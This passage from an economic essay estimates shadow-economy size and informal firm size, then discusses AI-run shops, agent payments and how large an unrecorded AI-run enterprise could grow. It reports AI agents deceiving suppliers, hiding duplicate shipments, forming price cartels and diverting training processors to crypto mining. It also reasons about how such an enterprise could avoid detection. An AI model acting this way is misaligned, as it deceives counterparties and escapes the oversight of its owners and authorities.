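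Outside the Baltic countries, how closely the MIMIC estimates match survey results depends on the survey. The Czech and Slovak MIMIC figures for 2008, 15.2 and 16.0 percent, are below the estimates by Lichard, Hanousek and Filer but well above Lichard's earlier estimates from food spending. In Germany, MIMIC gave about 16 percent for 2000, which the deduction would reduce to a little over 10 percent, while the Rockwool survey for 2001 found at most 4.1 percent. Schneider reprints an older comparison that shows a similar gap in Canada for 1976–1980. Household surveys gave 1.3 percent of GDP, tax audits 2.9 percent, the currency-demand method 6.3 percent and Feige's transactions method 26.5 percent.

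The definitions also differ so much that equal results would be odd. The managers' survey covers registered firms, the household surveys cover mainly wages, and the consumption methods cover income from any source that a family spends. The MIMIC figure is meant to include all of this, plus hidden sales by people no survey reaches. A correct MIMIC figure should therefore be clearly larger than any of the others, so a close match with one of them would suggest that at least one of the two is wrong.

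The surveys and the MIMIC model use different data, so close agreement between them on a common definition would independently support the model's estimates. Schneider finds agreement only in some countries and after a rough deduction, and the surveys disagree among themselves. This agreement supports the view that under-reporting is substantial in the Baltic countries, but the managers' answers already suggest that without the model. It only weakly supports the MIMIC levels for those countries and does not support the German ones. Schneider concludes that no method is superior and that all still have serious problems.

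## How large individual hidden businesses become

None of the estimates so far shows how many businesses produce the hidden output. The best evidence comes from developing countries, where informal businesses are common and many make so little effort to hide that a survey interviewer can walk in.

### Four workers or 126

For two decades, the World Bank has surveyed owners and managers of firms, including informal firms in some poor countries. The surveys cover workshops such as furniture makers, but not street sellers. La Porta and Shleifer (2014), in *Informality and Development*, report that the average formal firm in these countries has 126 employees and the average informal firm has 4. Value added per worker in informal firms averages 20 percent of the formal level, ranging from 1 percent in Congo to 70 percent in Cape Verde. Taken at face value, these averages mean that one formal firm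 produces as much as about 160 informal ones (126 ÷ (4 × 0.2)).

Age doesn't seem to explain why informal firms are small. The average informal firm had existed for nearly a decade, and its workforce was growing by 5 percent a year, compared with 10 percent in formal firms. At 5 percent a year, a firm would take about 52 years to grow from 4 workers to 50.

La Porta and Shleifer think the main reason is management. Only 7 percent of the informal firms had a manager with a college degree, compared with 76 percent of the formal ones. Ulyssea, Bobba and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Informality*, a review of the research, that firms that register generally don't go on to have higher sales, profits or employment, although most of the studies follow them for no more than three years.

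If La Porta and Shleifer are right, most informal firms would be small even if nobody enforced any rules, so their size is weak evidence of how large a well-run hidden business could become. The more relevant firms are those that could survive in the formal sector but stay out of it. *Firms, Informality, and Development* (Ulyssea, 2018) estimates how common they are in Brazil by fitting a model of firms' choices to the data. About 42 percent of informal firms could survive as registered businesses but earn more by staying unregistered. Another 49 percent are too unproductive ever to register, and the cost of registering keeps out the remaining 9 percent. These shares depend on the model, since nobody can observe how the same firm would have done had it made the other choice. But Ulyssea also finds that formal and informal firms work in the same industries and that their productivity overlaps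 substantially, so lack of skill can't fully explain why informal firms are small.

Counting firms can also give a misleading picture of where output comes from. *The Missing "Missing Middle"* (Hsieh and Olken, 2014) used data on all manufacturers in India, Indonesia and Mexico, including informal ones. About 90 percent of Mexican firms had fewer than 10 workers, and in India and Indonesia the share was close to 100 percent. The most common firm size in all three countries was one worker, compared with about 45 in the United States. If a country has 90 workshops with 3 workers each and 10 factories with 100 workers each, and a factory worker produces three times as much as a workshop worker, the workshops are 90 percent of firms but produce only 8 percent of output. Hsieh and Olken do find that output per worker rises with firm size, so the existence of many tiny firms doesn't prove that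 they produce most hidden output.

### Registered firms with unregistered workers

Ulyssea distinguishes two margins of informality. On the extensive margin, a business doesn't register at all. On the intensive margin, a registered business hires some workers off the books. Larger firms are less likely to be unregistered, and larger registered firms hire a smaller share of their workers off the books. But a registered firm can hide part of its workforce at sizes where few firms stay unregistered.

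Much informal work takes place in registered firms. Ulyssea (2024), in *Informality*, a presentation for the OECD, gives several figures:

- In Brazil, about 70 percent of firms are unregistered, but registered firms employ around 40 percent of informal workers. This is probably an underestimate, because the survey behind it covers only firms with up to five employees.
- In Mexico, registered firms employ 44 percent of informal employees, who make up 23.4 percent of those firms' workers.
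- In Brazil's six main metropolitan areas, 52 percent of informal workers are in firms with 11 or more employees, few of which are likely to be unregistered.

Derenoncourt, Gerard and colleagues (2025), in *Minimum Wages and Informality*, similarly find that about half of Brazil's informal employees work in formal firms.

Models of informality usually assume that the cost of breaking the rules rises with size, because inspectors notice larger firms more easily. As a simplified example, suppose payroll tax is 28 per worker, and hiding n workers has an expected cost of 2n² in fines and precautions. Hiding the first worker costs 2, the seventh adds 26 and the eighth adds 30. A registered firm therefore hides seven workers and declares the rest, so it hides 70 percent of its workers if it has 10 and 7 percent if it has 100. An unregistered firm has to hide all its workers. If it grows to 20,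 hiding them costs 800, while the payroll tax on them would be 560.

The numbers in the example are all invented, and real firms differ in how many workers they can hide. The example also assumes that costs rise with size, so it can't be evidence that they do. It does explain why a large business that hides something is usually registered. A registered firm with 500 workers that keeps a tenth of them off the books has 50 hidden workers, as many as a dozen average informal firms employ together. But the firm has an address and a tax number, and the authorities know it exists.

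Informal workers also aren't necessarily missing from the statistics. The Brazilian figures come from surveys in which people described their own jobs. Contract workers make up 36 percent of employment in Indian plants with more than 100 workers. Ulyssea treats them as similar to informal workers because hiring them avoids the costs of labour regulation, but contract labour is legal, and the plants don't have to conceal it.

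### Keeping employees quiet

An employer who hides wages or profits needs the silence of everyone who knows about it. In *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?*, Kleven, Kreiner and Saez (2015) use this idea to model why large firms mostly pay their taxes. They assume that a reasonably complex firm needs accurate records of its sales, purchases and wages, and that many employees see them. The firm can keep a second, false set of books for the tax authority, but any of these employees can reveal the true ones, whether after a quarrel with the boss, out of conscience or by mistake.

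If each employee who knows exposes the firm with probability p, and they act independently, the probability that all n of them stay silent is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The table gives this probability for two values of p:

| Employees who know | p = 1% | p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95.1% | 99.5% |
| 50 | 60.5% | 95.1% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 60.6% |

The firm doesn't need certainty, only good enough odds. Suppose it evades 100 in tax, and the penalty for being caught is the tax plus a fine of another 100. Evasion then gains 100 if everyone stays silent and loses 100 if someone talks, so it pays as long as the chance of silence is above one half. With p at 1 percent, that means up to 68 employees. In general, if the fine is θ times the evaded tax, evasion pays when

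(1 − p)ⁿ > θ/(1 + θ)

With a fine of half the tax, the limit rises to 109 employees. Modest fines can therefore deter a large firm even if the tax authority audits only after a tip.

The model covers a single period, but a hidden business has to keep its secret for years. If p, each employee's risk of revealing the secret, is 1 percent per year, the probability that five employees keep it for ten years is 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5 percent, the same as for 50 employees over one year. Staff turnover raises the risk, because former employees still know the secret and no longer have a job to protect. Kleven and colleagues mention that Japan lets laid-off workers claim unemployment benefits even if their employer never paid the contributions, which gives them a good reason to reveal that they worked there.

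Governments can also pay for information. The American tax authority offers informers 15 to 30 percent of the tax it recovers in cases above $2 million. If n employees share the gains from evasion equally, someone will inform if the reward is more than 1/n of those gains. At 15 percent, no more than six people could keep the secret. The actual limit is higher because an informer may lose a job and fall out with colleagues. Kleven and colleagues acknowledge those costs and say that if they are substantial, rewards can fully deter evasion only in firms with many employees.

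The result also depends on employees deciding independently whether to talk. In a family firm, personal ties make every employee unlikely to talk, and in a larger firm a single event, such as a wage cut, may anger everyone at once. If employees either all talk or all stay silent, a firm with 500 of them is no more likely to be exposed than a firm with one. Criminal organisations can keep many people quiet with threats, and Kleven and colleagues treat them as an exception.

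The most important qualification is that n counts only the people who know about the evasion, who may be far fewer than the people who work at the business. Kleven and colleagues also work out the case in which only employees with under-reported wages know. The firm then hides the wages of a few of its highest-paid people and reports everyone else's correctly, so the hidden share of wages falls towards zero as the firm grows. But a few accountants can set up a tax shelter that hides a large profit, and if five people know about it, the chance that none of them reveals it is still 95 percent. The model therefore limits how many people can share a secret but not how much money they can hide, and a business with no employees has no staff who could expose it.

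Danish tax audits found much less evasion in firms with more employees, which supports the model's main prediction. This is a correlation, however, and larger firms differ in other ways, including how much of their income outsiders report. The model's prediction that there will be few middle-sized firms is less certain. If evasion becomes unsafe beyond a certain size, some firms should stop growing just below it, and others should grow well past it so that the extra productivity makes up for the taxes. Kleven and colleagues cite research on this "missing middle" in support, but Hsieh and Olken find only a smooth decline in the number of firms as size increases. World Bank researchers call the literature inconclusive and point to the shortage of data that include informal firms. A smooth decline is compatible with the model if the safe size differs from firm to firm, as it would if p did.

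### Invoices, credit and premises

Customers also limit the size of a hidden business, particularly where there is VAT. A registered business can subtract the VAT it pays on purchases from the VAT it owes on sales, but only with an invoice from a registered supplier.

Suppose VAT is 20 percent and a carpenter uses 400 of wood to make tables, with 80 of VAT on the wood. If he is registered, he sells the tables to a restaurant for 1,000 plus 200 of VAT. The restaurant gets the 200 back and he gets the 80 back, so he earns 1,000 − 400 = 600. If he is unregistered, the restaurant won't pay him more than 1,000, because it has no VAT to reclaim. He can't reclaim the 80 either, so he earns only 520. A household can't reclaim VAT, so it would have to pay a registered carpenter 1,200. The unregistered one could charge it 1,150 and earn 670. (He also saves on income tax, which may tempt him to accept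 the lower price from the restaurant.)

A Brazilian study by Áureo de Paula and José Scheinkman, described in the review by Ulyssea and colleagues, found, as expected, that firms were more likely to be registered if their suppliers and customers were, and that stricter enforcement at one point in a supply chain raised registration elsewhere in it. Supply chains can also discourage registration, because a firm whose suppliers are all unregistered gets no tax credits. In La Porta and Shleifer's data, only 2 percent of informal firms sold to large firms, but that could also be because large firms didn't want what they made. La Porta and Shleifer visited workshops in Kenya and Madagascar and found the furniture made there extremely crude.

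Informal owners name finance as their biggest problem by far. Three-quarters of those surveyed in ten countries, mostly in Africa, expected registration to improve their access to it. Banks may want to see accounts, which many informal firms don't have. The owners may be wrong about registration, though. In a Sri Lankan experiment, firms that registered were no more likely to apply for a business loan. Some owners La Porta and Shleifer met complained that they couldn't afford tools, yet they kept several months of unsold stock, which they apparently didn't think of as capital.

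A business outside the law also can't easily use the courts to make a customer pay or a supplier deliver. Fewer than 10 percent of informal owners see the legal system as a serious obstacle, and fewer than 10 percent expect registration to give them a better legal claim to their property. Courts may still matter for growth, because a business that ships goods on credit to strangers has many more contracts to enforce than a four-person workshop that sells for cash.

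Many informal firms occupy their premises illegally and fear eviction, which makes it risky to install expensive machines. In some countries, owners also report losing up to 3 percent of their sales to theft.

Inspections put the most direct pressure on hidden businesses. In an experiment in Belo Horizonte, Brazil, a visit from a municipal inspector made an informal firm 21 to 27 percentage points more likely to register, while information and free registration had no effect. In Mexico, researchers used almost half a million random workplace inspections to study registered firms that hired off the books. The inspections moved some workers onto the books, but a year after the first inspection, formal employment was 11 percent lower at inspected firms than at others. Inspections changed firms' behaviour in both studies, but they were assigned at random, so the results don't show whether inspectors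 usually target larger firms.

Hsieh and Olken looked for signs of size-based enforcement at an Indian threshold of 100 workers, above which stricter labour rules apply, and at revenue thresholds for VAT in Indonesia and for higher taxes in Mexico. If crossing these thresholds were very costly, many firms would stay just below them, but Hsieh and Olken found no economically meaningful clustering there. Either the rules cost less than people suppose or governments don't enforce them strictly. Hidden businesses therefore probably face risks and costs that rise gradually as they grow, rather than a fixed size limit.

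### Officials who already know

Exposure threatens a hidden firm only if someone acts on it. Suppose each employee has a 1 percent chance of reporting the firm, but a bribed or overworked tax office follows up only one report in ten. The chance that any given employee triggers punishment is then 0.1 percent, and a firm with 500 informed employees has a 61 percent chance of escaping it, compared with less than 1 percent if the office followed up every report. If one bribe stops every investigation, the number of employees no longer affects the firm's risk of punishment.

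Some large state enterprises in Ukraine recorded only part of their output in the 1990s, under-reporting on a scale this model would normally rule out. Envelope wages are another arrangement that many employees know about, although Kleven and colleagues associate them mainly with small firms in eastern Europe.

Governments also tolerate informal work for reasons unrelated to bribes. Ulyssea and colleagues cite a 2005 argument by Tito Boeri and Pietro Garibaldi that governments leave large informal sectors alone because stricter enforcement would raise unemployment. Later models give conflicting results on whether it would. But when Brazil cut its import tariffs, informal work rose more in regions with weak enforcement, unemployment there did not rise, and registered plants there were more likely to survive. A local official who cares about jobs may therefore have good reason to enforce the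 rules less strictly.

Tolerated informal businesses can add up to a very large total even when each one is small. In a study of 32 developing countries, Pierre Bachas and colleagues classified household purchases by place of sale. They counted supermarkets as formal, and markets and street stalls, which operate where inspectors can see them, as informal. In Rwanda, the informal share of spending was 90 percent for the poorest tenth of households and 70 percent for the richest tenth. In Mexico, the shares were 55 and 25 percent.

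Large registered firms can also buy from a hidden network. Kleven and colleagues point out that a firm can contract out its cleaning or maintenance to small businesses that evade taxes and therefore charge less. The evasion may be large in total and depend on one big customer, but each contractor has only a few employees who could reveal it.

### How much of the total is in small units

The evidence that wholly unregistered businesses are small is fairly consistent across countries and surveys, but there is much weaker evidence that hidden output as a whole comes from small businesses. Roughly half of Brazil's informal employees work for registered firms, some of them large, and the Italian statistical office attributes more of its adjustment to misreporting by registered firms than to irregular labour. Hidden output therefore includes everything very small unregistered businesses produce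 and part of what larger, registered ones produce. These surveys mostly count firms and workers, so none of them gives the two parts as shares of GDP.

Italy's 3.28 million full-time equivalent irregular workers would form 820,000 businesses if they worked in groups of four, the average size in the World Bank surveys. Each business would produce about €98,000. At the same output per worker, a hidden business with value added of €1 billion would need about 41,000 workers, and it is hard to imagine all of them keeping quiet without official protection.

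The surveys would probably miss a large hidden business if one existed, because its owner would have more to lose from an interview than a furniture maker with four workers. The Brazilian survey that shows unregistered firms becoming rarer with size stops at five employees, so the claim that few firms with 11 or more are unregistered is an extrapolation. Hsieh and Olken's data cover only manufacturing, and their Mexican data cover only businesses with fixed premises. Household surveys are a better check, because a large unregistered employer would have many workers who might mention their jobs to an interviewer.

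Almost all of this evidence also measures size by number of employees, so a trader with two assistants and €50 million in hidden sales would count as a very small firm.

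## AI systems running businesses and handling money

AI systems can find suppliers, set prices, answer customers and interview job applicants. Since 2025 several have run small shops with real money, mostly at a loss. All of these shops belonged to companies with their own accounts and payrolls, so none was hidden. An AI-run business could stay hidden if its owners concealed it, or if the AI system earned and spent money for itself rather than for a person or company.

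### A shop in Anthropic's office

In early 2025 the AI company Anthropic had one of its Claude models run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office messaging system. Andon Labs, an AI safety company and Anthropic's partner in the experiment, restocked the shop and played the part of the wholesaler.

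The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer, and for a while told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. It also sold tungsten cubes at a loss and gave discount codes to people who argued for them.

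Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better software and shops in three cities. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. One of the most useful changes was a rule that Claudius had to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Adding a second AI agent as chief executive helped less. It cut discounts by about 80 percent but tripled refunds, and it approved requests to go easy on a customer about eight times as often as it refused them. (One of its messages gave revenue of $2,649 against a quarterly target of $15,000, and got the difference wrong by $64.)

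People still had to approve every purchase, stack the shelves and prevent some bad decisions. The agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that American law has banned such contracts since 1958. Claudius also offered an employee work as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

The improved shop did badly with less friendly customers when Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test it in their newsroom. It started with $1,000. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, it bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ran out of money.

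Sales in all these experiments were small. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports total sales of just over $14,000 from seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. The agents could pay Andon Labs to restock the machines.

### A simulated year

Andon Labs also tests models in a simulation, where it can compare them under the same conditions. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It pays $2 a day for the location, finds suppliers, negotiates by email and deals with late deliveries and refund demands. Its score is its final bank balance.

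The best model so far, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, finishes with $15,515 on average. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) adds three newer models:

| Model | Average final balance | Cost of running the model for the simulated year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $810 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $104 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | not stated |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $476 |

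The simulated business has no staff, so its gain is roughly its value added. GPT-6 Astra gains about $15,000 a year, less than the roughly €24,500 that the average off-the-books worker in Italy produces. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, so the best model makes about a quarter of that. The record score has risen by about $820 a month and would reach $63,000 in almost five years at that rate. But progress may speed up or slow down, and newer models don't always do better. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 made less than Claude Opus 5, which averaged $11,182.

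The models earned some of the money dishonestly. Claude Opus 5.5 sent a new supplier a false list of its previous distributor's prices, each about a fifth below what it had paid. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for, and Grok 4.7 wrote itself a note to keep quiet about duplicate shipments. In a version of the test where models compete at the same location, Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its games. GPT-6 Astra made the most money and never lied. These results cover dishonesty towards suppliers, customers and competitors, but they don't show what a model would report on a tax return.

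### A shop on the high street and a café

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop, Andon Market, in San Francisco. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave $100,000 and a corporate credit card to Luna, an agent based on Claude. Luna hired two people and chose the stock, which includes candles, board games and books about AI.

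The shop lost about $13,000 early on, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which summarises a Bloomberg report. Luna calculated that it needed to earn about $500 a day to break even. By September, Luna's budget had fallen from $100,000 to $60,000. SFGate's reporter, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon and wrote that revenue was far below the cost of running the AI model. Rent probably matters too, since five months of it comes to $37,500, almost as much as the whole decline, if Luna's budget has to cover it.

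Luna depends heavily on its staff. One of them told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist. He sometimes ignores instructions to look for something in the back because that would leave the shop floor unattended. In August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that people first had to remind Luna of the policy it had written.

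Andon Labs' café in Stockholm has similar problems. Its manager is Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini. PBS reported in May 2026 that the café had made more than $5,700 in sales since mid-April but had less than $5,000 of its budget left. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes an account of some of Mona's early mistakes. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches.

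Neither business is hidden. Andon Labs obtained the permits for the San Francisco shop and is the legal employer of its staff, which gives them guaranteed pay and full legal protection, according to Fortune (2026). Monitors in the shop display its sales to the dollar. If the company reports its figures properly, the shop's output is counted in GDP like any other shop's, although official records need not mention that an AI system manages it.

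### Who has to give a name

An AI system can't open an ordinary bank account in its own name, because banks have to identify the person or company that owns the account. Cryptocurrency doesn't have this barrier, because a wallet is essentially a secret key that authorises payments, and any program can generate one. Most payments by AI agents use stablecoins, digital tokens that an issuer promises to exchange for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually one dollar each.

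The best-known system for such payments is x402, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase built. A program requests data from a website, and the website returns a price. The program signs a stablecoin payment, an intermediary settles it on a blockchain, and the website delivers the data. The buyer needs "no account, no card and no human approval", according to Splunk's *The Agent Economy*.

Other companies have built systems that keep a person or company in charge of the money. Google's AP2 uses signed "mandates", which CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* describes as instructions setting out what an agent may do, under what conditions and within what limits. Visa has a protocol that helps shops recognise legitimate agents, and OpenAI and Stripe have one for buying things through a chatbot. In March 2026, Stripe and Tempo also launched a payment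 protocol for machines.

The payment methods behind these systems leave different records:

| Means of payment | Who has to be identified | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Stablecoins in a self-held wallet | Nobody, until the owner exchanges them through a regulated company | A public list of addresses, amounts and times, without names |
| x402 | Nobody, in order to pay | The same public list, and perhaps the seller's own log |
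| Payment cards, including purchases by an agent | The cardholder and the seller, to their banks or payment companies | Bank and card records with names |
| Google's AP2 | Depends on the card or wallet behind the payment | The signed mandate, and the record of the payment itself |

A business that accepts cards is hard to hide because American payment companies report each seller's yearly card receipts to the tax authority, whether or not the sale goes through an AI agent's protocol. The Danish audits found almost no evasion on income that third parties report.

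Unlike cash, stablecoin payments leave a public record, but the record shows an address instead of a name, so the income may still appear in no official record. HMRC had a similar problem with the foreign bank accounts that it couldn't match to a taxpayer. The owner's name may come out later, when the coins go through an exchange that checks identity, and the main issuers can freeze coins at a particular address. But an AI agent that spends its coins directly on computing or data may not need an exchange.

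### From $2.6 billion to $1.6 million

Estimates of how much AI agents spend through x402 differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

Bitquery, a blockchain data company, counted 18.3 million x402 payments worth $2.59 billion in August 2026. One blockchain, Arbitrum, carried 90 percent of the money but only 1.9 percent of the payments, an average of around $6,700 per payment. An agent buying data typically pays a fraction of a cent. Trading venues and services that move money between blockchains use the same payment system, and their transfers look the same in the data. Most of the $2.59 billion therefore has little to do with agents buying things.

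Much of the remaining activity isn't commerce either. In wash trading, someone trades with themselves to make a market look busy. If the owner of two wallets sends $100 from one to the other and back 50 times, the blockchain shows $10,000 of payments although nobody has sold anything. The analysis firm Artemis looks for such patterns. *AI agents are starting to buy things. But how much?* uses its filter on one 30-day period:

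| x402 payments over the same 30 days | Amount |
|---|---|
| Reported total | $24 million |
| Found on the blockchain | $3 million |
| After removing wash trades | $1.6 million |

Other figures are in the same range. CryptoSlate says filtered volume fell 77 percent from its November 2025 peak of $5.15 million, which leaves about $1.2 million. Forkast gives $28,000 to $40,000 a day, or roughly $0.8 to $1.2 million a month. Both also rely largely on Artemis, so they aren't independent confirmations. According to Four Pillars, Artemis keeps the details of its filter secret so that wash traders can't evade it. The filter marked an average of 64 percent of transactions as artificial between November 2025 and February 2026, and 90 percent on the worst day.

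Even genuine payments may not come from AI agents. An ordinary script that buys the same data every hour looks much like an agent that does only one job. The blockchain analysis company TRM Labs treats programs that repeatedly pay one service as scripts and acknowledges that this may undercount agents. It also found that x402 payments in late 2025 were largely speculation.

At $1.6 million a month, x402 payments would total about $19 million a year, less than a millionth of American GDP. This is turnover, so the value added is smaller. The total also leaves out payments that agents make in other ways. Luna, for example, has a corporate card, so its purchases would appear only among ordinary card payments.

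People measuring the shadow economy usually worry about missing unrecorded production. Here there are plenty of records, but most don't correspond to any production.

### Processors diverted to mining

Claudius and Luna spent money that a company had given them for the purpose. *Let It Flow* (2025), a report by the developers of an AI agent called ROME, describes the clearest case of an AI system taking resources without permission. During training, the agent diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency.

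Mining pays people in new coins for running calculations, so software can use it to earn money without customers, suppliers or staff. That makes it much simpler than running a shop. But the developers owned the processors, paid for the electricity and could switch the machines off. The agent used their computing power for an unauthorised purpose, which is very different from running a business that covers its own costs.

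The shops offer no comparable example involving money. Luna and Claudius had trouble keeping the money they were given, and in Claudius's case any unearned gains usually went to the customers.

### On whose account

The evidence is strongest for AI in recorded companies. In Project Vend, Andon Market and the Stockholm café, an AI system managed many of the daily decisions of a small business, while people did the physical work and corrected its mistakes. In September 2026 Andon Labs announced Pion, a platform for handing a business over to AI agents with access to email, a phone and banking. Pion is still an early version with a waiting list.

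The same abilities would be useful to people who run hidden businesses. In its account of the first office shop, Anthropic warned that criminals could use AI managers to earn money for their activities. The experiments don't test this prediction, and the payment data can't, because a wallet address doesn't show whether its owner pays tax.

There is even less evidence of AI systems operating on their own account. Anthropic wrote that more capable systems might one day have reason to acquire resources without human oversight, and some researchers have projected what a self-sustaining population of such systems could earn. The mining case comes closest to being an example, but it took place on the developers' own computers. None of the AI-run businesses described above kept its profits, paid for its own computing or could have continued without its owners' support.

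In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), where Claude agents bought and sold things for the company's staff, one agent offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls as a present for itself. Its user had said it could spend up to $5.

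## How large an unrecorded AI-run enterprise could grow

An unrecorded, profitable AI-run business could grow very large before it changed any national statistic. Its size would depend on the people and companies it dealt with.

### Ten million, a billion and a hundred billion

This section considers three hypothetical enterprises, with annual value added of $10 million, $1 billion and $100 billion. American GDP was $30.76 trillion in 2025, the average of the quarterly figures in the Federal Reserve Board's *Gross Domestic Product (GDP); Total, Transactions*. The statistical discrepancy, the gap between GDP measured by spending and by income, was $229.6 billion that year, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Gross Domestic Product (GDP); Statistical Discrepancy, Transactions*. The International Monetary Fund projects world GDP of $123.6 trillion, according to Voronoi's *The World’s 50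 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*.

| Value added | Share of US GDP | Share of world GDP | Share of the US discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.00003% | 0.000008% | 0.004% |
| $1 billion | 0.003% | 0.0008% | 0.4% |
| $100 billion | 0.33% | 0.08% | 44% |

(The American figures predate a revision of everything since early 2021, which BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) scheduled for 30 September. BEA is the Bureau of Economic Analysis. No plausible revision would change the table much.)

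The first two enterprises are far too small to notice in GDP. BEA publishes growth to one decimal place, and a tenth of a percent of GDP is about $31 billion. Routine revisions are also larger than either enterprise. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised third-quarter growth, before adjusting for inflation, from an annual rate of 5.6 percent to 6.2 percent within weeks of the first estimate. That added roughly $45 billion at an annual rate to the level of GDP, as much as 45 enterprises of the middle size. A business without staff pays no wages, so nearly all its value added is profit, but neither enterprise would stand out in corporate profits, which rose by $384 billion in the second quarter and $206 billion in the third.

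Even $100 billion might not stand out in the totals. The Federal Reserve Board's *Gross Domestic Product (GDP); Statistical Discrepancy as a Percentage of GDP, Transactions* ranges from −1.5 percent in 2006 to 2.3 percent in 1993. The discrepancy moved by more than 0.33 percentage points in seven of the 15 years to 2025. Between 2022 and 2023 it rose from almost zero to 1.2 percent, a change of $326 billion. Movements like these could hide an enterprise that took several years to reach $100 billion. Statisticians would have a better chance of noticing it in the detailed figures for each industry, where $100 billion is a large amount and the supply of a product has to match its use.

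National totals therefore set no useful limit on the two smaller enterprises. Any limit would have to come from a bank, supplier, customer or authority that deals with the business directly.

### How the accounts would treat it

Suppose an AI-run business sells translations for $10 million a year. It spends $6 million on rented computing and $1 million on advertising, so its value added is $3 million. The computing provider and the advertising company report their sales, and the income side of the accounts includes the wages and profits those sales pay for, so it is missing only the $3 million.

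The amount missing from GDP measured by spending depends on who buys the translations. If a business buys them, nothing is missing, because the business recovers their cost in the price of its own product, which GDP includes when it reaches its final buyer. Households are final buyers themselves. If statisticians measure household spending by asking sellers, and don't know about this seller, the whole $10 million is missing. The $7 million of computing and advertising doesn't fill the gap, because statisticians treat it as an input to some other product.

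| Who buys the translations | Missing from GDP by spending | Missing from GDP by income | Effect on the discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 0 | $3 million | +$3 million |
| Households, measured through card records or household surveys | 0 | $3 million | +$3 million |
| Households, measured through sellers | $10 million | $3 million | −$7 million |

An unrecorded business can therefore push the discrepancy in either direction. If it sold 70 percent of its translations to businesses and 30 percent to households of the last kind, $3 million would be missing from both sides and the discrepancy wouldn't change at all. So the $229.6 billion isn't a ceiling on unrecorded output. (This follows from the accounting identities. There is no actual case to check it against.)

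The example also shows how far turnover and value added can diverge. At the same 30 percent margin, an enterprise with value added of $1 billion has sales of $3.3 billion, and all $3.3 billion has to pass through somebody's payment system. In the other direction, an enterprise that spends its entire revenue on rented computing has almost no value added, however many machines it runs. Its spending appears in full as the sales of cloud companies. (Accountants might treat some of the computing as investment in software, which would restore part of the value added.)

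Two other cases are hard to place in GDP statistics. International rules assign a company without physical premises to the country where it is registered, so it is unclear which country's GDP should include an unregistered business that runs on rented servers. And when an AI system uses computing power without permission, as the ROME agent did to mine cryptocurrency, no sale takes place. The owner of the processors pays for the electricity and records it as an ordinary cost.

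### Which limits carry over from human firms

There is evidence about what keeps hidden human firms small. Nobody has documented a large hidden business run by AI, so any claim about how the same limits would apply to one is an inference. The table lists the evidence and the inferences separately.

| Limit | Evidence from human firms | An AI-run enterprise (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| Employees can inform | Danish audits found less evasion in firms with more employees | Much weaker, since few people need to know |
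| Inspectors can visit | An inspection made informal firms in Belo Horizonte 21 to 27 percentage points more likely to register | Weaker for a business that only rents servers |
| Poor management | 7 percent of informal firms had a manager with a college degree | Weaker if AI systems become good managers, which their shops don't yet show |
| Business customers want invoices | Brazilian firms were more likely to register if their customers had | About the same |
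| Third parties report income | Danes failed to declare only 0.3 percent of such income | Stronger, since the business can't easily take cash |
| Little access to credit and courts | Informal owners named finance as their biggest problem | Stronger, since an AI system can't sign a contract in its own right |

The first row matters most because a business without employees avoids the main risk in the model by Kleven and colleagues, which is that staff will inform on it. But outsiders can also expose a business. Staff at its computing provider and payment companies look into odd accounts, and customers complain. Each of these outsiders is less dangerous than a disgruntled bookkeeper because none of them sees the full books. There are many more of them, however, and they have no share in the profits to protect.

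AI systems might also make it easier to split a large business into many small ones, because copies of one system could coordinate them. Huge numbers of tiny firms run by people already produce part of the economy's hidden output, but nobody runs them as one enterprise, because coordinating thousands of kitchens and workshops takes managers, who would know about the whole operation.

Whether splitting an enterprise into smaller units helps it survive depends on how much the units have in common. Suppose a $1 billion enterprise consists of 100 units of $10 million, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of being discovered in any year, a figure made up for illustration. If finding one unit doesn't lead investigators to others, the enterprise loses an average of five units a year, or 5 percent of its business, which a profitable enterprise could replace. If finding one leads investigators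 to all the others, the enterprise's chance of surviving the year is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. Units run by copies of the same software could have a lot in common, including how they write, set prices and make payments, but nobody has measured how easily investigators could link them.

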